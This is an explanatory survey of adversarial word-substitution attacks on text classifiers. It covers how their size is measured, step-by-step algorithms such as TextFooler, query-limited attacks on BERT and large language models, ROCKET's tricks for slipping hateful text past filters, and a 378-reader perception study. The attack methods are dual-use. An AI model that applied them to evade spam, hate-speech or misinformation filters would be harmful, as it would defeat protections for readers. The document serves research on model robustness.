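# Perturbation Size and Human Perception in Adversarial Attacks on Text

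## Adversarial changes to text and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, but that a person would still judge as before. Computer-vision researchers coined the term in 2013 for photographs that an image classifier mislabelled after changes too faint to see. Attacks on text followed from about 2017, targeting programs that sort reviews into positive and negative, filter spam or flag fake news. Many of these attacks replace a few words with near-synonyms. The number of replaced words matters because each replacement may change how a reader judges the text or reveal the tampering.

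Adding a single letter to a text can change how a model classifies it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) attacked a version of BERT, a language model from Google, that they had trained to classify movie reviews. The model correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When "film" was changed to "films", the model labelled the review positive, although it still clearly advises against watching.

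BERT is the *victim model* here, the model that the attack tries to fool. An attack that replaces some of the words in a text is a *word-substitution attack*, and its *attack success rate* is the share of attempted inputs on which it causes the victim model to make a mistake. Some researchers use "adversarial example" more broadly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary input. The narrower sense is the useful one for questions of size, because a change can only be measured against an original.

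Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) point out in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing emails are all meant for human readers, so the altered text must get past an automatic filter and still work on the person who reads it. A phishing email in garbled English may pass the filter but fail to fool its reader. A fake news story reproduced in the paper may also fail to convince readers, because an earlier attack got it past a detector by inventing names such as "Donald Hobo". Human perception may not matter when a company only tallies a classifier's verdicts on thousands of reviews and nobody reads them.

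People also differ in how much alteration they will tolerate. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, people watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and don't mind a badly cropped picture as long as they can follow the fight. But a voice assistant command hidden in a television advertisement must not arouse suspicion in anyone who overhears it. Morris and colleagues give an example for text that resembles the boxing match, in which people who download an illegally shared PDF know that someone has altered it but don't mind as long as the meaning survives.

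### Four ways to measure a change

*Perturbation size* means how much of the input an attack changed. For word-substitution attacks it is normally the number of changed words, and the *budget* is the largest size an attack may use. The *perturbation rate* divides that number by the length of the text. If an attack changes k words out of n,

perturbation rate = 100 × k / n.

The soundtrack review has ten words, so its one changed word gives a rate of 10%. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) average these percentages across all the texts in a test set.

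Count and rate can give very different measures of an attack's size. Changing two words is a rate of 20% in a 10-word sentence but 1% in a 200-word review. If the attack on the review changed five words instead, it would be larger than the attack on the sentence by count but still much smaller by rate, at 2.5%.

This happens with real attacks too. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, and reported its average perturbation rate against BERT on five text datasets. Multiplying each rate by the average text length gives a rough estimate of the number of words changed.

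| Texts attacked | Average length in words | Perturbation rate | Changed words (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 20 | 16.7% | 3 |
| Short news items | 43 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 13.9% | 21 |
| Long movie reviews | 215 | 6.1% | 13 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 11.7% | 104 |

The attacks changed the smallest percentage of words in the long movie reviews, but the fewest words in the short ones. The full news articles had an unremarkable rate of 11.7%, which amounted to around a hundred changed words each. Papers on attacks mostly report the rate. Some mix the two measures. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for example, define size as a number of words but sort their texts into bands by percentage.

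Neither figure depends on which word replaced which. *Character edit distance*, usually the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "film" to "films" takes one edit. The measure works well for misspellings but poorly for changes in meaning. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, fooled a classifier partly by replacing "terrible" with "horrific" in a damning review, which takes five edits and leaves the review just as damning. Changing "love" to "hate" takes only three edits but reverses the meaning.

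To get at meaning, researchers compare *vector representations* of the two texts. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings should get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors p and q is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖),

which equals 1 when they point the same way. Many attacks accept a replacement only if this score stays above some threshold.

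This method is weak because the encoder can make mistakes. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the encoder scored the pair at 0.93. TextFooler's threshold, as Morris reports it, is 0.5, and another well-known attack uses 0.8, so the swap would pass both. Text length also affects the score, since a single swap changes it less in a longer text.

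Perturbation rate and similarity score were closely related in Jin and colleagues' text-classification results, where a linear regression gave an r-squared of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). Those results come from a single attack, so they don't show that the two measures are interchangeable across attacks. Singh and colleagues compared attacks that pick replacements differently, using the same short movie reviews and the same victim model. Their own attack changed 21.4% of the words, about two-thirds more than the 12.9% changed by a rival called BAE, but the average similarity scores were close, at 0.83 and 0.85 respectively.

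In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) used the vector-based distance as the size of a change and looked for the smallest change that would flip each text's label, once with TextFooler and once with BAE. They then ranked the texts from easiest to hardest to attack under each method. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations from 0.03 to 0.17 across three victim models and two datasets, where 1 would mean the same order. Raina and Gales attributed this to the attacks' different rules about which replacements are allowed. The smallest change that fools a model therefore depends on the text, the model and the attack, so it makes little sense to quote it for the text alone.

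### Changes that escape the eye and changes that keep the meaning

A digital photograph typically stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference when one pixel is raised from 120 to 121. Text can't be changed in such small steps. There is nothing between "film" and "films", and even the mildest replacement changes the letters on the page. Alzantot and colleagues write that in text, "all changes are perceptible".

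Word vectors can be changed in tiny steps, but a slightly shifted vector generally corresponds to no word, according to Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. The attacker then has to pick a real word nearby, so the change is again a whole word. Their survey also notes that one small edit can greatly change the meaning of a text. Deleting a negation reverses a sentence's sentiment, whereas altering a single pixel in a picture of a cat does not turn it into another animal.

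Whether a change is perceptible depends on whether the reader can see the original. Anyone comparing the two versions of the soundtrack review can find the extra "s", but a person who sees only the altered version sees what looks like an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who might need a change that people cannot tell from the original and one who needs only an input that looks real by itself. Word-substitution attacks can at best produce text that looks real by itself.

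Morris also distinguishes between visual and semantic imperceptibility. Visual attacks alter characters in ways that a fast reader may miss, such as swapping two letters inside a word. Semantic attacks replace whole words. The reader can see the new word, but the attacker hopes the meaning stays the same.

The most extreme visual changes to text are invisible. Computers store characters as codes, and some characters with different codes look alike on screen, while others do not show at all. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes work by Boucher and colleagues in which sentences that look identical to the original still fool classifiers. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) put look-alike characters into students' exercises, using ones that people read easily but popular language models fail to recognise. The rule that every change to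 text is visible therefore applies when one visible word replaces another, but not when only the underlying codes change.

Counting changed words does not distinguish changes by how noticeable they are or how much they alter the meaning. Replacing a letter in "film" with a look-alike, changing "film" to "films", and replacing "Skip" with "See" at the start of the review each change one word out of ten. The first change is invisible, the second is minor, and the third reverses the review's advice.

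### What readers can be asked to judge

If the size of a change indicates so little about the result, an attacker needs other requirements as well. Morris and colleagues sort these into four kinds of constraint and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same. "A winter's day" breaks this constraint.
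- Grammaticality: the change must not bring in errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters. A version with "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's" fails, even if a patient reader can still make out the line.
- Non-suspicion: the text must look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same, but Shakespeare never used "gonna".

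Overlap is the only one of these criteria that a computer can check by counting. Non-suspicion depends heavily on the setting, since a sentence that would go unnoticed in a kindergartner's homework might stand out in an academic paper. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still lists meaning preservation, fluency and validity as things to check in addition to whether the model's label changed.

Studies with human readers base their main terms on questions that people can answer. The definitions here largely follow Dyrmishi and colleagues. An altered text has *validity* if human readers give it the same label as the original, and *label agreement* is the percentage of their labels that match. *Meaning preservation* is stricter and requires readers to agree that the changes left the meaning intact. *Naturalness* is the degree to which a text reads as if a person wrote it, and two percentages measure it.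 *Suspicion* is the percentage of texts that readers judge to have been altered by a computer, and *detectability* is the percentage of changed words that they correctly identify.

A changed text can easily have one of these properties without the other. One review in the collection that Singh and colleagues attacked reads "skillful as he is, mr. shyamalan is undone by his pretensions". BAE changed "mr" to "love". The result, "skillful as he is, love. shyamalan is undone by his pretensions", is valid but unnatural, because it is plainly still a negative review and plainly has something wrong with it. The version of the soundtrack review that begins "See the film" is natural but invalid, because it reads smoothly but has the opposite label from the original.

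An attack can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. In a news item about a space-tourism bill, another attack in the same study changed the day of the Senate's vote from Wednesday to Thursday, which made that fact false but left the story's topic the same. Preserving meaning is therefore normally a stricter standard than preserving the label, though Morris and colleagues found an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

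Even suspicion and detectability can differ. One review in the same collection contains the misspelling "laugther" in its original text. If an attack changed other words in that review, a reader could rightly suspect the altered copy because of the typo, but score zero on detectability by picking "laugther" as the changed word.

Authors use the word "valid" in two senses, which causes confusion. Jin and colleagues call an adversarial example valid if the victim model's label changes and the similarity score stays above the threshold, with no human judgment involved. Dyrmishi and colleagues call it valid if people still give the text its original label. The swap from sitting men to standing women is valid in the first sense but not the second, because the original sentence followed from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side and the new one contradicts it. The victim model correctly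 labeled the new sentence a contradiction, with 99.9% confidence. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples because they fool the encoder that was meant to check the similarity.

A newer practice is to have a large language model do this checking. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack for situations where the attacker can query the victim model only a few times. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge label consistency and fluency, and also had human evaluators classify texts. GPT-4o is far better than a similarity score for this purpose, but its judgments are still predictions of what people would say. Validity here always means that human readers give the altered text its original label.

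## Why attacks try to change few words, and how they do it

The preference for small changes in text attacks comes from image research. Gilmer and colleagues trace it to 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, which introduced the term "adversarial examples" and produced altered photographs that typically looked unchanged to people. If two pictures look the same to a person but the classifier labels them differently, the classifier must be at fault. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted well over fifty papers on defending classifiers in which the attacker had to alter an ordinary input while staying within a fixed distance of it.

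### The argument for changing few words

The argument for changing only a few words in a text is that the correct label should stay the same and a reader should notice nothing odd. The model's new answer is then a mistake due only to the model.

The main reason to change few words is to keep the correct label the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack fails if it changes the correct answer along with the model's answer, because the model has then made no mistake. Small changes to a photograph rarely change its correct label, but replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a review. Each replacement in a text might alter its meaning, so making fewer replacements reduces that risk without removing it. Jin and colleagues reason this way when they target the most influential words in order to alter as little as possible.

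The argument holds even if readers notice the change. A reader who finds "Skip the films" a little odd can still tell that the review is negative, so the error is the model's. The change has to go unnoticed only if the attacker also needs to deceive a reader.

Researchers could check both claims by asking people, but Raina and Gales note that this is slow and expensive, so most attacks rely on something a computer can measure. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the usual form,

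G(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where x is the original text, x′ the altered one, G a measure of distance between them and ε the largest distance allowed. If G counts changed words, ε is the word budget. A number has taken the place of the human observer in the original definition, and for years nobody checked how well it did the job. Dyrmishi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers generally preferred smaller changes but had not measured how much the size affected readers.

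### A greedy attack, step by step

Most word-substitution attacks work by trial and error. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes the general pattern as a series of changes, each lowering the probability the model assigns to the true label, until the model picks a wrong one. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, works this way. It needs only the label and confidence score the model returns for each text, not access to the model's internals. It is also *greedy*, meaning it picks the replacement that looks best at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

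1. Rank the words by importance. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Remove common function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
3. Take the most important remaining word and list up to 50 candidate replacements. These are the words whose vectors lie closest to it, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in a collection of word vectors built for finding synonyms.
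4. Filter the candidates. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the sentence encoder must score the resulting text above a similarity threshold.
5. Submit a version of the text with each surviving candidate to the model.
6. If any candidate flips the label, keep the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence the most, and return to step 3 with the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

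The importance score in the first step has a simple formula. Write F_Y(X) for the model's score for the correct label Y on text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. Then

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If deleting the word flips the label to another label Z, the attack adds Z's gain, F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X), to the word's importance. Suppose a model scores the soundtrack review from the previous section at 0.80 for negative and 0.20 for positive. If deleting "buy" lowers the negative score to 0.70, the importance of "buy" is 0.10. If deleting "Skip" flips the label, with scores of 0.30 for negative and 0.70 for positive, the importance of "Skip" is (0.80 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.20) = 1.00, so the attack would start with "Skip".

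In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a reviewer complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed the model's prediction by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These edits changed three of the twelve words, or 25%.

Jin and colleagues say the filter compares each new version of the text with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares each new version with the text as altered so far. If the filter follows the pseudocode, every step could pass while the meaning drifted a long way.

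The ranking in step 1 allows the attack to succeed while changing few words. Jin and colleagues tested the ranking on short movie reviews by comparing it with choosing words at random, changing 16.7% of the words in both cases. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% with random choice and to 11.5% with the ranking.

The similarity filter makes TextFooler change more words. With the filter, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in the short reviews and 6.1% in the long ones. Without it, the attack changed 14.8% and 4.0%, and fooled BERT more often. The filter rejects replacements that would have flipped the label sooner, so the attack has to change further words. But the filter also keeps the texts closer in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.65 for the short reviews, against 0.58 without it. Changing the fewest words therefore requires different replacements from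 keeping the meaning.

### Size as a result of the search

TextFooler has no limit on the number of words it may change. It stops when the label flips, so the size of the change is

K = the smallest k for which f(x_k) ≠ y,

where x_k is the text after k replacements, f(x_k) is the model's label for it and y is the correct label. K depends on the model as much as on the attack. In the long movie reviews, TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words to fool a convolutional network, an older and simpler kind of model, and 6.1% to fool BERT. Jin and colleagues also retrained BERT on texts that had fooled it and attacked it again. The rate on short reviews rose from 16.7% to 21.0%, and BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

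When an attack changes many words in a text, it is usually because the model's prediction was hard to change, perhaps because many of the words point to the same label. By then the attack has also moved on to lower-ranked words and may have used up those with good synonyms. So if readers object more to heavily changed texts, the number of changes may not be the only reason. To isolate the effect of that number, a researcher would have to change two words, then four, then eight in the same text, whether or not the model's prediction had already changed.

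Attack papers normally average the perturbation rate over successful attacks, so a limit on effort excludes the texts that would have needed the most changes. Let K be the number of words an attack must replace to succeed on a text. If the attack may replace at most B words, the average number replaced in its successes is E[K | K ≤ B], the expected value of K among texts where K is no larger than B. Raising B can only add larger values, so this average stays the same or goes up. A low perturbation rate may therefore mean that the attack succeeded only on the easy texts. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports a rate of 1.6% on Yelp reviews for one victim model with 100 queries per text, but the attack succeeded on 12.9% of those reviews. On short movie reviews, it succeeded on 51.5% and changed 6.0% of the words.

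A poor search can also change more words than necessary. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) criticize greedy attacks for this in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their attack uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions of a text and extends the most promising ones. The attack can also leave a word unchanged if no replacement helps. By their counts, somewhat over a third of its 6,503 successes changed a single word.

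An earlier comparison by Alzantot and colleagues shows how much the search method affects an attack's success rate and the share of words it changes. They tested a greedy search and a genetic algorithm, using the same routine to choose replacements in both. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, combines the ones that come closest to fooling the model, and makes new changes to the combined texts. On long movie reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7% of the words, compared with 52% and 19% for the greedy search.

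Fazla and colleagues also found that small changes often alter a text's meaning or turn it into nonsense. On fact-checking texts, the altered versions that fooled the most robust model they attacked scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity in characters and 0.84 for similarity in meaning. But when human evaluators judged a sample of altered texts, nearly all from attacks on that model, they found that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model that proposed the replacements caused the changes in meaning, because a word can fit a sentence perfectly and still mean the opposite of the word it replaces. They attribute much of the nonsense to the attack's ability to delete words.

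### Where the limits come from

Some attacks cap the number of words they change. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of the words in movie reviews, which they had shortened to 100 words, and 25% in a task where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The only reason they gave was that a higher cap would let more attacks succeed but produce worse texts. *TextAttack* (2020), a widely used software library of attacks, includes this attack with a cap of 20%.

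The 20% cap allowed 20 changed words in a 100-word review. The sentences in the other task averaged nine words, so the 25% cap allowed only two changes, and successful attacks came close to that limit, changing 23% of the words on average. Alzantot and colleagues attributed the lower success rate on that task, 70% against 97% for reviews, partly to the short sentences.

BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacements, can change at most 40% of a text's words. That allows eight changed words in a 20-word review and about 350 in an 885-word news article. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) list its limits alongside those of three other attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran all four against BERT on short news items and on Yelp reviews of under 80 words.

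| Attack | Cap on changed words | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on news | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | none | 0.878 | 85% | 90% |
| PWWS | none | none | 65% | 92% |
| BERT-Attack | 40% | 0.2 | 79% | 93% |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | 14% | 32% |

BERT-Attack and BAE both take their candidates from a BERT model, but BERT-Attack has a far looser similarity threshold and succeeded several times as often. PWWS takes its candidates from a dictionary of synonyms and has no further limits. Even the settings for a single attack differ between sources. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.7 between a word and its replacement, while Hauser and colleagues give the minimum as 0.5. Results reported for "TextFooler" in two papers may therefore come from attacks of different strictness.

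Dyrmishi and colleagues say that nobody had measured how readers react to different numbers of changed words before 2023. If they are right, none of these caps can have come from such measurements. The caps are best read as engineering choices that trade attack success against how the output looks.

### Fewer queries, more changed words

Many commercial systems return only a label, without a confidence score. An attack on such a system cannot rank words by how far the score falls, so it usually starts by replacing words at random until the label flips. It then restores original words or swaps in closer synonyms for as long as the label stays wrong. Each check requires a query, which costs money, and sending many near-identical texts may expose the attacker.

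These attacks change more of the text when they are allowed fewer queries. *LBA* compares five of them on short movie reviews, with BERT as the victim model, and also includes TextFooler, which has access to the model's confidence scores. The table shows the percentage of words changed.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 31.0% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
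| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| LBA | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| TextFooler | 11.4% | 13.9% | 14.9% |

TextFooler's perturbation rate rises with more queries because it changes words one at a time and, with few queries, runs out on difficult texts. It succeeded on 14% of the reviews with 50 queries and on 73% with 150, and the additional successes required changing more words. The other five attacks share a starting procedure and so have the same success rate, which was already 91% with 50 queries. They used the extra queries to undo changes.

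Like competing attacks, LBA starts from a random version of the text, but it then records which positions have produced wrong labels and uses that record to choose which new versions to query. It also scores each version for quality, with half the weight given to changing few words. Its advantage was largest on long texts. With the smallest query limit, 400, it changed 4.2% of the words in long movie reviews, while the four competing attacks changed between 14% and 23%.

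The LBA paper then had GPT-4o label the texts produced with the smallest allowances and say whether it fully understood them. On Yelp reviews, HLA had changed 34% of the words and LBA 8%. GPT-4o gave the original label to nearly the same share of texts from each, 93% for HLA and 95% for LBA, but it reported fully understanding 16% of HLA's texts and 32% of LBA's. The understanding figures lack a baseline because GPT-4o did not rate the unaltered reviews in the same way.

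For short movie reviews, by contrast, GPT-4o gave the original label to only 66% of LBA's texts and 61% of HLA's, compared with 91.5% of unaltered reviews. Some of the altered texts may have changed in meaning, while GPT-4o may have mislabelled others, as BERT did. Ten volunteers who labelled short reviews produced with 100 queries chose the original label only slightly more often, 70% of the time for LBA and 63% for HLA, which suggests that many of the texts had become harder to judge.

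Other attacks change more words to cause more errors. Singh and colleagues built GAversary, a genetic algorithm that chooses replacements to fit the surrounding words. On short movie reviews, it changed 20.7% of the words and cut BERT's accuracy from 84% to 20%. BAE changed 13.7% of the words and cut accuracy to 36%, while A2T changed 12.0% and cut it to 60%. On short news items, GAversary changed 12.3% of the words and cut BERT's accuracy from 95% to 73%, while the other two attacks changed between 7% and 8% and left it above 80%.

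GAversary's design explains much of this. It ranks its altered texts only by how close they come to a wrong answer, with no penalty for extra replacements, and texts in its first generation already have up to five changed words each. Its average rates amount to roughly four changed words in a short review and five or six in a news item. Both are close to that starting number, so the number of changes probably depends as much on this setting as on the models' resistance. Singh and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for replacements in future versions. They recommend the current version for tests in fields such as finance and medicine, where exposing every weakness may matter more than keeping the text realistic.

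### Large language models as victims

Word substitutions also work on large language models, though they often require changing more words. *LBA* includes attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and a small version of GPT-4o, all old models by 2026. With 200 queries per Yelp review, LBA fooled BERT on 97% of the texts and changed 8% of the words. It fooled the small GPT-4o on 51% and changed 22% of the words, or about 34 words in a review of average length. The rival attacks changed almost a third of the words.

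Vicuna was an exception, so a larger model is evidently not always more robust. On short movie reviews, attacks succeeded in 97% of cases against Vicuna and 91% against BERT, and they needed fewer changes against Vicuna.

Researchers have also attacked larger commercial models. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) tests attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) finds that changing a few characters easily misleads large language models in simple classification tasks, even though their internet training data should have contained many typing errors. Unlike conventional classifiers, large models can also refuse to answer. *PivotAttack*, whose victims include the open models Qwen and Gemma, excludes these refusals from its results.

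### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. Subtle changes often help an attacker, because they may make the attack easier to deny or let it be used for longer. But an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change can try an obvious one. Researchers had put much effort into altering stop signs so that self-driving cars would misread them, and Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal can knock the sign over instead.

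They also questioned whether an attack has to start from an original text. The standard rules give the attacker an ordinary input to modify, but a spammer usually writes the message from scratch and can choose any wording that conveys the advertisement and gets past the filter. Perturbation size is undefined in that case because there is no original to compare the message with.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) brought the objection to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that people who post abuse online want to get past the filter and have their abuse understood, and don't care how many changes that takes. In ranking an attacker's goals, they therefore put fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes and good prose.

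A program called ROCKET imitates such attackers with crude tricks, such as splitting "foolish" into "foo lish", swapping letters, or adding irrelevant words like "peace" to the end of a message. In tests where the attacker sees only the filter's decision, ROCKET succeeded 72% of the time on one collection of hateful tweets, while TextFooler, a published attack, succeeded 10% of the time. Human annotators then scored how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning, from 0 to 2. On toxic messages, ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87, and BERT-Attack, another published attack, 0.35.

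ROCKET changed the text more drastically than the word-substitution attacks but preserved its meaning better, because readers can recognise the original word in "foo lish" but not in a badly chosen synonym. This is evidence against using the size of a change to judge how well it preserves meaning, at least when comparing different kinds of change. However, ROCKET got only 1% of messages past the filter on one collection of spam and 6.5% on another.

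Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree, because fake news and phishing must also persuade a reader. Chen and colleagues partly agree with them, accepting that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Later work has kept the requirement that altered texts read naturally. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses the security tasks that Chen and colleagues collected, but still scores its altered texts for similarity, fluency and grammatical errors.

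Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who will read the text, and sometimes nobody will. Singh and colleagues mention programs that measure the sentiment of published reviews to advise investors on what to buy and sell. An attacker who plants text to mislead such a program only needs it to produce the wrong score, and can change as many words as that takes. Malware is a clearer example from outside text, because the altered program has to run but does not have to convince anyone.

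Other readers know about the alterations, or can see them, and don't mind. Someone who receives an insult with a space in the middle of a word still understands it. Badly chosen replacements can still ruin the attack by destroying the meaning, but it doesn't matter if the changes are visible. Dyrmishi and colleagues go too far when they dismiss all unnatural texts as irrelevant threats, since this kind of abuse does harm even when it looks odd.

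The argument for changing few words is strongest when the reader suspects nothing, like the target of a phishing email. The email has to keep its meaning and look as if a person wrote it, and every replaced word puts both at risk. But the number of changes matters only if the attacker starts from an existing email. An attacker who writes a new one only has to make it convincing.

Chen and colleagues limit their objection to security and agree that small changes matter when developers add altered texts to a model's training data. Each altered text keeps its original label, so a replacement that reverses the meaning teaches the model a wrong answer.

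## A survey of 378 readers that varied the share of changed words

Attackers limit the number of changed words because they assume readers will then understand the text as before and notice nothing odd. In 2023 Dyrmishi and colleagues tested that assumption on 378 readers. They had first reviewed how 16 earlier papers used people to evaluate attacks. Three had no human participants, and ten had between two and twenty, including TextFooler with two. The one large study had 297 participants but tested naturalness only for single words. None of the papers examined whether the size of the change mattered.

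### How the survey worked

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine attacks from the TextAttack library at their default settings: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE, FGA, IGA, PSO and Kuleshov. Like BERT-Attack and BAE, CLARE takes its replacements from a language model, but it can also insert and merge words. FGA is a faster version of the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA and PSO are two other searches modelled on evolution. Kuleshov is a greedy search named after its inventor.

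The victim models were copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The movie reviews came from the IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes collections, and the business reviews came from Yelp. The attacks produced 25,283 altered texts that the models misclassified. No text in the survey was longer than 50 words.

Dyrmishi and colleagues sorted the altered texts into eight bands by perturbation rate, from "up to 5%" to "35% to 40%". They randomly selected up to 50 texts for each combination of attack and band, for a total of 3,168. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, so they have no texts in the upper four bands.

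The questionnaire had three parts.

1. Participants saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, one at a time and never with the original alongside. For each one they chose a label (positive or negative), answered whether it respected grammar rules, rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who chose "computer-altered" then marked the words they thought had changed.
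2. Participants saw four more altered texts and learned how many words had changed in each. They had to pick exactly that many.
3. Participants saw the same four texts next to their originals. They answered whether the changes had introduced grammar errors, and rated from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes") whether the meaning had survived.

The instructions said that a program had altered some texts by replacing words, but did not mention synonyms. Each participant saw one text from each attack. Of the 378 adults, 178 answered advertisements on LinkedIn and university networks, and the rest came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. By their own description, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

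### Results across all sizes

Readers gave 71.86% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They judged 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. They found 45.28% of the changed words when they did not know how many had changed, and 52.38% when they did.

| Attack | Label agreement | Suspicion | Words found, number unknown | Words found, number known | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
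|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 45.3% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 39.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 65.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
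| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.7% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 2.72 | 2.47 |

Five of the nine attacks (BAE, CLARE, PSO, BERT-Attack and PWWS) had significantly lower label agreement than the unaltered reviews. All nine raised far more suspicion than unaltered text did. Across attacks, label agreement correlated strongly with the rating for meaning (about 0.87, computed from the table) but barely with suspicion (0.09). Kuleshov's texts nearly always kept their label, yet readers suspected almost two-thirds of them.

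Readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 points of disagreement. Those 17 points could have arisen in two ways. If the attacks reversed the sentiment of a share q of the reviews and left the rest as clear as before, then

0.888(1 − q) + 0.112q = 0.719,

which gives q = 0.22. If they instead made a share q so muddled that readers had to guess, 0.5 takes the place of 0.112 and q comes to 0.44. The same score could therefore mean that 22% of the reviews were reversed or that 44% became unreadable.

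Reversal fits CLARE's results better. Its label agreement of 55.4% is close to chance, but readers rated its texts the second clearest of the nine and tied for lowest at keeping the meaning. Most likely they understood many of these texts well enough, but took them to mean something different from what the original reviewer had written.

Readers gave altered texts an average clarity rating of 2.60, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones, and clarity was closely tied to suspicion. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The second figure is only four percentage points above the rate for unaltered reviews.

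However, these readers knew that a program had altered some of the texts, and they had to judge each one. Someone reading Yelp would probably suspect fewer texts. The comparison between altered and unaltered texts is more informative than either percentage alone, since the instructions affected both.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) object in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how suspicious a reader is. They compare a review in which "graced" has become "gaced", which could pass for a typing error, with one in which "american teen comedies" has become "usa childish comedies". A reader who suspects both gives the same answer for each, even if one seems more suspicious. Pooling several readers' verdicts on a text can't make up for this, because the survey collected fewer judgements of altered texts than it had texts.

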